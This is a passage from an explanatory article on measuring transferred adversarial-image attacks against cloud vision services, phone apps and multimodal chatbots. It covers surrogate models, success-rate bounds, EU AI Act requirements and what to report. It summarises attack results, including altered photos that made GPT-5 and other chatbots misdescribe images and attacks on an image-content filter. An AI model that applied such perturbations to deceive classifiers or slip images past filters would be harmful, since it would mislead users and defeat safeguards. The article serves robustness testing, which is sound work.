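| CDA (generator) | 86% |
| GAPF (generator) | 94% |

With 100 pictures, the 95% interval is about 45% to 64% for the basic attack and 55% to 74% for DI, so the test is too small to rank the attacks in the middle of the table. GAPF clearly leads, with an interval of about 87% to 97%, but generator attacks are also the easiest to see.

These rates are much higher than Mao and colleagues' 23.2% on the same service, despite the smaller perturbation budget of 16/255. Better attacks explain some of the difference, but even the basic iterated attack reached 55%. Much of the rest is probably due to how Zhao and colleagues defined success. They used no label mapping and counted any change in the top label, so a change from "Dog" to "Carnivore" was a success. When several correct labels have similar scores, a very small change can reorder them. That would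 also fit Zhao and colleagues' observation that most attacks other than the generators had fairly similar rates on this service.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) handles long lists of labels another way in its test of Baidu Cloud. It reports two rates for each attack, one for pictures whose top label is wrong and a stricter one for pictures with no correct label among the top five. The stricter rule doesn't count attacks that only reorder the top five labels, and it needs no threshold. The paper's attack did at least 5% better than its competitors under both rules, but the test used only 60 pictures, so a lead of five percentage points would amount to three pictures.

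### Why the rate before the attack matters

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) introduces an attack called GGS and tests it on four Chinese cloud services with ε = 16/255. At each step, GGS averages gradients from 20 points around the current image, using each gradient to choose the next point. The paper gives the share of images that each service labelled correctly before and after the attack. The last column below, calculated from those figures, gives the smallest possible share of originally correct answers that GGS made wrong.

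| Service | Correct before | Correct after MI-FGSM | Correct after GGS | Correct answers lost to GGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% | 44.8% | 15.7% | at least 80.7% |
| Tencent | 47.0% | 24.7% | 13.9% | at least 70.4% |
| Baidu | 48.5% | 29.7% | 10.9% | at least 77.5% |
| Huawei | 64.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% | at least 66.3% |

Tencent's share of correct answers, for example, fell by 33.1 points from 47.0%, so the attack made at least 70.4% (33.1/47.0) of the initially correct answers wrong. The true share is higher if the attack also corrected some earlier errors.

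GGS cost Alibaba a larger share of its correct answers than Tencent, although Tencent's error rate after the attack was slightly higher, at 86.1% against 84.3%. The first column explains the difference, since Tencent was already wrong on 53% of the pictures before the attack. Its starting accuracy of 47% may reflect the way the researchers compared labels as much as the quality of the service.

Huawei's accuracy of 25.0% under MI-FGSM looks odd, because MI-FGSM is an old and fairly weak attack, and seven of the eight other attacks left Huawei with between 33.8% and 49.8%. The table may contain an error, or the service may have changed between runs.

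Alibaba's loss of at least 80.7% is far above the average of 6.4% in Mao and colleagues' test. GGS is a much stronger attack than most of theirs, and the 80.7% comes from a single good setting, whereas the 6.4% is an average over many. The two tests also used different pictures, different rules for correct labels and perhaps different Alibaba models. Operators can replace a model without telling customers, and Mao and colleagues note that Amazon says its service keeps learning from new data. A tester should therefore send the altered and unaltered pictures at about the same time and record the date.

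### Services that answer in sentences

Many people now ask a general chatbot what is in a photograph. Its model can describe the picture in free text, so there is no fixed list of labels to map.

The GGS paper also tested five such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using images crafted against three surrogates at once. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 43.1% for GPT-4o and from 85.6% to 61.1% for Gemini Pro. This means at least 44% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 29% of Gemini Pro's became wrong. The surrogates were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so an attack can carry over even to a far larger model trained for a different purpose. The five tested models are now old, and the rates may not hold for their successors.

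*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two ways of scoring such answers. In the first, the researchers ask the model to say yes or no when asked if the picture is a photo of the correct category. In the second, they ask it to name the main object in the picture, then use another language model to check whether the reply names the correct category or a synonym. The attack succeeds if the reply names neither.

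The judging model replaces a label mapping and can make the same mistakes. If it rejects "flower" as a label for a rose, the attack's success rate will be higher than if it accepts that label. The yes-or-no question avoids this problem, but it reveals what to look for, which may help the tested model recognise a damaged picture. With either method, the tester can measure the baseline by asking the same question about the unaltered pictures.

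*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) presents a more recent attack that makes newer models describe something that isn't in the picture. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all used through their ordinary web pages, described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In a test with 50 pictures, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5, and 90% to 92% of the time after JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads.

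The 94% rate depends on the cut-off chosen for how similar the model's description must be to the intended one. On three other measures for the same pictures, the rates were 96%, 50% and 24%. The attack also uses the model's responses to decide where to change a picture, so it may do better than a purely transferred attack would.

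## What a measured success rate shows about an app

The success rates in the previous sections run from below 2% to almost 100%. Each one measures how often a particular set of altered pictures caused errors, and another set with changes no larger might have caused many more. A transferred rate is therefore a lower bound on the damage that changes of a given size can do to an app.

### Why the rate is a lower bound

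Among pictures the app classifies correctly when unaltered, let R be the share for which at least one change within the perturbation budget makes the app's answer wrong. R depends on the app, the pictures and the budget, but not on any surrogate or attack.

For the i-th clean-correct picture, let rᵢ be 1 if such a change exists and 0 if it doesn't. Let tᵢ be 1 if the change that the tester tried caused an error, and 0 if it didn't. The tester's change is one of those the budget allows, so tᵢ can be 1 only if rᵢ is 1. Averaging over all T pictures gives

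Q/T = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_T) / T ≤ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T = R

The flower app misnamed 72 of 160 photographs under the first attack, so R for those photographs is between 45% and 100%. The second attack made the app misname 20 more, which raised the lower bound to 57.5%. Further attacks can raise this bound but not lower it.

A high rate is therefore much more informative than a low one. If a transferred attack succeeds on 90% of the pictures, the app is weak at that budget, no matter how the tester chose the surrogate. If it succeeds on 5%, the app may be robust or the surrogate may be a poor match, and the tester can't find out which by testing more pictures. If an attack failed on all 160 flower photographs, the 95% interval for the transferred rate would be 0% to 2.3%, but R could still be 100%. For Zhou and colleagues' plant-disease classifier, the transferred rate was 1.96% and the direct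 rate was 100%.

Only a proof can put an upper limit on R. *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a draft standard from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers the use of formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a certain robustness property. If someone proved that no change within the budget could alter the app's answer for 30 of the 160 photographs, R could be at most 130/160, or 81%. Such a proof requires the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't supply one.

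### When the bound holds

The bound applies only to the pictures in the test. To extend it to flower photographs in general, the tester has to allow for sampling error. The interval for 72 errors in 160 pictures is 37% to 53%, so a cautious tester would say that R is at least about 37% for photographs of the same kind. The tester can't extend the result to other kinds of photograph.

The budget must match too. R cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A rate measured at 12/255 is therefore also a lower bound on R at 16/255, but not at 8/255. A film on the lens can change some pixels by far more than 8/255, so its success rate gives no lower bound on R for small changes to an image file.

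The argument also assumes that the app always gives the same answer for the same picture. If the answer varies, an error that appears under attack may have occurred without the attack, so the rate can exceed R. Wrong labels in the test set, or a label mapping that omits acceptable answers, can have the same effect.

Errors that random noise would also have caused don't break the bound, because noise within the budget is one of the allowed changes.

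### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a tester compares two apps using the same budget, the same surrogate and the same 200 pictures, all of which both apps classify correctly. The tester cannot see the numbers in the second row of the table.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-correct pictures | 200 | 200 |
| Pictures for which a harmful change exists | 180 (R = 90%) | 120 (R = 60%) |
| Pictures on which the transferred attack succeeds | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
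| Share of the vulnerable pictures that the attack finds | 22% | 83% |

The tester would conclude that app A is much more robust than app B, although harmful changes exist for 1.5 times as many pictures in app A. The 95% intervals are 15% to 26% for A and 43% to 57% for B, so the difference between the transferred rates is real, and testing more pictures would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

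If c is the share of vulnerable pictures that the attack finds, then

transferred rate = R × c

R is a property of the app, while c depends mostly on how well the surrogate and the attack suit the app. The tester measures only the product of R and c. The surrogate used against App A is a poor match, perhaps because the app's developer trained the classifier on private photographs. An attacker with a better surrogate could find many of the 140 vulnerable pictures that this test missed.

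If R is close to 100% for every model in a comparison, the ranking depends almost entirely on c. Direct attacks fooled Zhou and colleagues' nine classifiers nearly every time, and such high rates are probably common. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* tested five network designs for classifying skin cancer with AutoAttack and found that all the models with ordinary training were highly vulnerable. Deng and colleagues found no sign of a defence against adversarial examples in any app they surveyed. A tester who gets a low transferred rate from an ordinary app should therefore suspect the surrogate before concluding that the app is robust.

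In practice, comparisons between targets also depend on the attack. *LatAtk*, which introduces an attack of the same name for medical images, reports success rates for transferred attacks on models that classify skin lesions into seven types. The table gives some of these rates as percentages.

| Surrogate | Target | FGSM | LatAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet50 | 18.23 | 77.08 |
| VGG16 | DenseNet | 14.58 | 47.07 |
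| VGG16 | Inception-v3 | 18.75 | 48.44 |
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 18.23 | 45.67 |
| ResNet50 | DenseNet | 18.23 | 85.96 |
| ResNet50 | Inception-v3 | 16.15 | 52.60 |

With VGG16 as the surrogate, Inception-v3 is half a point ahead of ResNet50 under FGSM, effectively a tie, but ResNet50 is 29 points ahead under LatAtk. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, VGG16 and DenseNet tie exactly under FGSM but are 40 points apart under LatAtk. A tester who used only FGSM would have judged the two models in each pair equally robust.

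A third attack, VMI-FGSM, gives a clearer reversal. Among the three targets attacked from VGG16, Inception-v3 is the easiest to fool under FGSM but the hardest under VMI-FGSM. However, the paper lists the same VMI-FGSM rates with both surrogates, 41.34% for DenseNet and 33.95% for Inception-v3. Two exact matches are unlikely by chance, so some of these numbers may be copying errors.

### A mean of 66.6% and seven models out of 41

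Cao and colleagues' mean success rate of 66.60% on ten apps is compatible with Deng and colleagues' survey, in which transferred attacks defeated only seven of the 41 models that gave nothing but answers. Cao and colleagues averaged the rates of all their apps, while Deng and colleagues counted only models on which the success rate passed the 80% threshold. If the rate were 100% on seven of the 41 models and 60% on the other 34, Deng and colleagues would count seven defeats, and the mean rate would be 66.8%.

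Applying the 80% threshold to the ten apps narrows the gap. Their success rates range from 34.98% to 91.10% and average 66.60%, so between one and six of the apps must reach 80%. This puts their model-level rate between 10% and 60%. The survey's model-level rate is 7/41, or 17%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 31%, so the two results are compatible.

The true rates may still differ, since the two tests used different surrogates, pictures and kinds of app. The survey's larger perturbation budget (16/255, compared with 12/255) can't explain its lower result, because a larger budget should have made its attacks more successful.

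Some studies divide by all altered pictures, including those that the target already got wrong. If e is the error rate after the attack and b the baseline error rate, then at most b of the errors were there before, and so

R ≥ (e − b) / (1 − b)

The flower app misclassified 20% of pictures before the attack and 52% after it, so the formula gives 40%. This is a little below the 45% found by counting only pictures that the app classified correctly before the attack. The next table uses the same formula to put results from different kinds of study on one scale.

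| Test | Budget | Result | Implied lower bound on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates trained on ten apps' answers | 12/255 | 66.60% of clean-correct pictures, on average | 66.60%, on average |
| A model that the survey counts as defeated | 16/255 | at least 80% of sampled pictures | about 69% |
| FGSM on four cloud services | about 25/255 | about 21% of all altered pictures | about 13%, on average |
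| Film on the lens, DermoApp | no limit per pixel | 76.1% of clean-correct melanomas | none for a pixel budget |

The 69% figure is based on an assumed baseline error rate of 35%, the least favourable end of the range that Deng and colleagues report for most models. The 13% figure for the cloud services is based on a rough guess that they would have misclassified 9% of the pictures without an attack. Among the ten apps, the bound is less certain for the two whose pictures came without labels.

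The cloud services have the lowest bound despite the largest budget, but this doesn't show that they are the most robust. The four services run unknown models trained on private data, and Mao and colleagues averaged over many surrogates instead of picking the best, both of which tend to lower c. GGS, a newer attack, later turned at least 66% of the correct answers into wrong ones on each of four Chinese services.

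### No surrogate is best for every app

The best surrogate also differed between studies. VGGs did best on the fruit app, no family was consistently best on the cloud services, and ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B1 were reportedly best for the skin lesions in Oda and Takemoto's *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* (2025). The best choice may depend on the target and the attack, as the figures in *LatAtk* suggest. Against DenseNet, the LatAtk attack succeeded 85.96% of the time with ResNet50 as the surrogate and 47.07% with VGG16. With FGSM, the success rates for the two surrogates differed by less than four percentage points.

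Mao and colleagues' mixed results with pretrained surrogates suggest that a surrogate can resemble a target in some ways but not others, and that different attacks may depend on different kinds of resemblance. Overall similarity to the target may therefore not be enough to choose a surrogate.

A tester's effort seems better spent on the attack algorithm than on the surrogate's depth. In Mao and colleagues' regressions for object recognition with ResNet surrogates, differences between the four services explained 64.5% of the variation in the misclassification rate. Adding the surrogate's training method raised this to 65.6%, and adding the attack algorithm raised it to 89.9%. Adding the surrogate's depth made no further difference. The analysis covers only one family of surrogates, so it doesn't show whether the choice of family matters.

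### Choosing surrogates by similarity

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a systematic way for developers to choose surrogates when testing a model before release. Their premise is that nobody can test every possible attack. With ε = 8/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical input can take up to 17 values, so the number of possible altered versions of one picture has more than 185,000 digits.

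Cox and Bunzel base their argument on regions of harmful changes. They cite a 2017 study by Tramèr and colleagues, which found that adversarial examples that transfer can fill a continuous region with about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap. Full coverage would require finding every overlap between the target and every possible surrogate. Cox and Bunzel also cite a proof that a related problem is computationally hard, but the proof concerns outliers in the training data of a much simpler kind of classifier, so it adds little support for their argument about altered test images.

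They recommend using at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, with at least one very similar to the target and one very different. Similar surrogates should produce attacks that transfer well to the target, while dissimilar ones are less likely to repeat the same attacks and may expose weaknesses that the others miss.

To measure similarity, they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond to the same pictures. The developer shows n pictures to both networks and records the activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. For each network, the developer then makes an n × n table showing how alike the activations are for every pair of pictures. If the tables are K and L, the score is

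CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L) )

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is large when two tables have high and low values in the same places. The division in CKA keeps the score between 0 and 1. Two networks that both treat roses as alike and tulips as different from roses will score higher than two networks that group the pictures differently from each other. In the simplest version of CKA, if each layer produced only one number per picture, the score would be the square of the ordinary correlation, so a score of 0.55 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.74, and a score of 0.35 to about 0.59.

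Cox and Bunzel suggest counting surrogates as similar if they score at least 0.55 and dissimilar if they score at most 0.35. These cut-offs come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared many standard convolutional networks. Scores ranged only from 0.32, for a VGG-11 and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, for two small networks designed for phones and similar devices. The mean was 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.05, so each cut-off is two standard deviations from the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of pairs would meet each cut-off. A developer could easily find that no standard network qualifies as similar, and Cox and Bunzel say that developers should adjust the values to their own case.

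The evidence that CKA predicts transfer is also limited. Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree, a simple prediction model, to estimate the success rates of transferred attacks. It was over 90% accurate for C&W and for the black-box attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. Klause and Bunzel call for more research before anyone generalises them. The accuracy for C&W may mean little, because that attack hardly transferred to the cloud services, and a rate that is always near zero is easy to predict. Cox and Bunzel report no experiment comparing their choice of surrogates with a random one.

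An outside tester can't use CKA, because it requires the target's activations. A developer has both the activations and the weights, so they can attack the model directly, which usually gives a tighter lower bound on R than any surrogate does. Testing with surrogates estimates how much damage someone without the model file could do, which matters most for a model on a private server. An on-device classifier reaches every customer as a file, so the direct attack matters more for its developer.

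Outside testers can still follow the general idea. They can use surrogates from several network families, only some of them trained on the app's answers, and count the pictures for which an attack made on at least one surrogate fools the app. Instead of CKA, they can measure how often each surrogate's answers match the app's.

### What European law and standards require

Cox and Bunzel present their method partly as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which they say now requires organisations to quantify the risk from adversarial attacks. The Act's main provision on the subject requires less. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article sets no perturbation budget, test method or maximum success rate. Under it, the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks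 and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ from the training data for ordinary reasons, such as a change of lighting. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar division. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults, while its fifth covers attackers and explicitly requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples "where appropriate". In the Act's terms, a test with transferred attacks therefore concerns cybersecurity, while a test with blurred or badly lit photographs concerns robustness.

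Most image apps are outside these rules, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A flower app is unlikely to count as one, though a skin-cancer app sold as a medical device might. The rules also haven't taken effect yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

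Detailed requirements are supposed to come from harmonised standards. If a developer follows one, the system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked a small group of experts in October 2025 to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A year later, only a standard on quality management had appeared.

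The most relevant draft for adversarial attacks is CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, which was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. According to DIN, the German standards institute, it covers adversarial examples and sets objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a separate draft, prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. Until CEN and CENELEC finish these standards, a tester can't say whether a given success rate passes or fails a European requirement.

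### A wrong label and harm to a user

An attack success rate counts wrong labels, but many wrong labels harm nobody. If an app calls a dog rose a field rose, its user loses little. If it calls a poisonous mushroom edible, the user could die, whereas a user told that an edible mushroom is poisonous only misses a meal. Flinn points to a similar imbalance in skin-cancer apps, where the main danger is a missed melanoma.

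A test with transferred attacks measures only the success rate, but harm also depends on how often attackers get altered pictures into the app, which mistakes those pictures cause, and what the user does next. Suppose attackers alter ten of the 10,000 mushroom photographs that users submit. With a success rate of 50%, five of the ten get wrong labels. If one of those five labels a poisonous mushroom as edible, and half of users would eat a mushroom labeled edible without checking further, the expected number of poisonings is 0.5. Doubling the success rate would double that number, but so would doubling the number of altered pictures or the share of users who trust the app.

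Deng and colleagues estimate that 20% to 30% of the 245 models in their survey perform tasks that matter for security. The largest groups are face recognition, with 23 models, and identity-card recognition, with 14. They also describe a filter for sexual and other unsuitable images that 19 social and video apps share. A user could attack this filter to get an unsuitable image through, harming whoever receives it. Deng and colleagues instead made the filter reject a harmless picture of a dog, using a perturbation budget of about 36/255. This shows that a large change can cause the filter to make mistakes, but not that an attacker could hide an unsuitable image with a small one.

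Dash-cam apps pose a different risk. Deng and colleagues imagine an attacker who puts an altered picture of a red light or stop sign on a car, so that the app in the car behind misleads its driver. They tested the app only on image files. To cause harm on the road, the picture would also have to work when filmed from a distance and in motion, and the driver would have to trust the app over the view through the windscreen.

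### What to report

A published success rate is useful only if readers know what it bounds and can repeat the test. The table lists the information they need, using the flower test as an example, with some details invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| App and device | Version 4.2 on a Pixel 6, tested on 3 November 2026; the model runs on the phone |
| Images | 200 of the tester's own photographs, 20 of each of ten flowers, each of a different plant |
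| Filter | 160 named correctly before the attack; baseline error rate 20% |
| Counting rule | Top answer only; a list of accepted names for each flower; a blank screen is an error; one trial per picture |
| Budget | 8/255 of the brightness range, measured after saving the pictures as PNG files |
| Surrogates and attacks | Network, training data and settings for both attacks, and each attack's success rate on its own surrogate |
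| Controls | Random noise at full budget: 8 of 160 wrong (5%, interval 3% to 10%); unaltered pictures submitted twice |
| First attack | 72 of 160 wrong (45%, interval 37% to 53%) |
| Either attack | 92 of 160 wrong (57.5%, interval 50% to 65%) |

The app's version matters because an update can replace the model without any visible change. If some of an app's errors would be dangerous, the tester should also give separate counts for each category and each direction of error. Publishing the pictures, or at least the result for each one, lets others add new attacks to the same count and raise the lower bound.

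The tester can report that changes of at most 8/255 fooled the app on 92 of the 160 photographs. This doesn't make the app 42.5% robust, because other changes within that limit might still fool it on the remaining 68.
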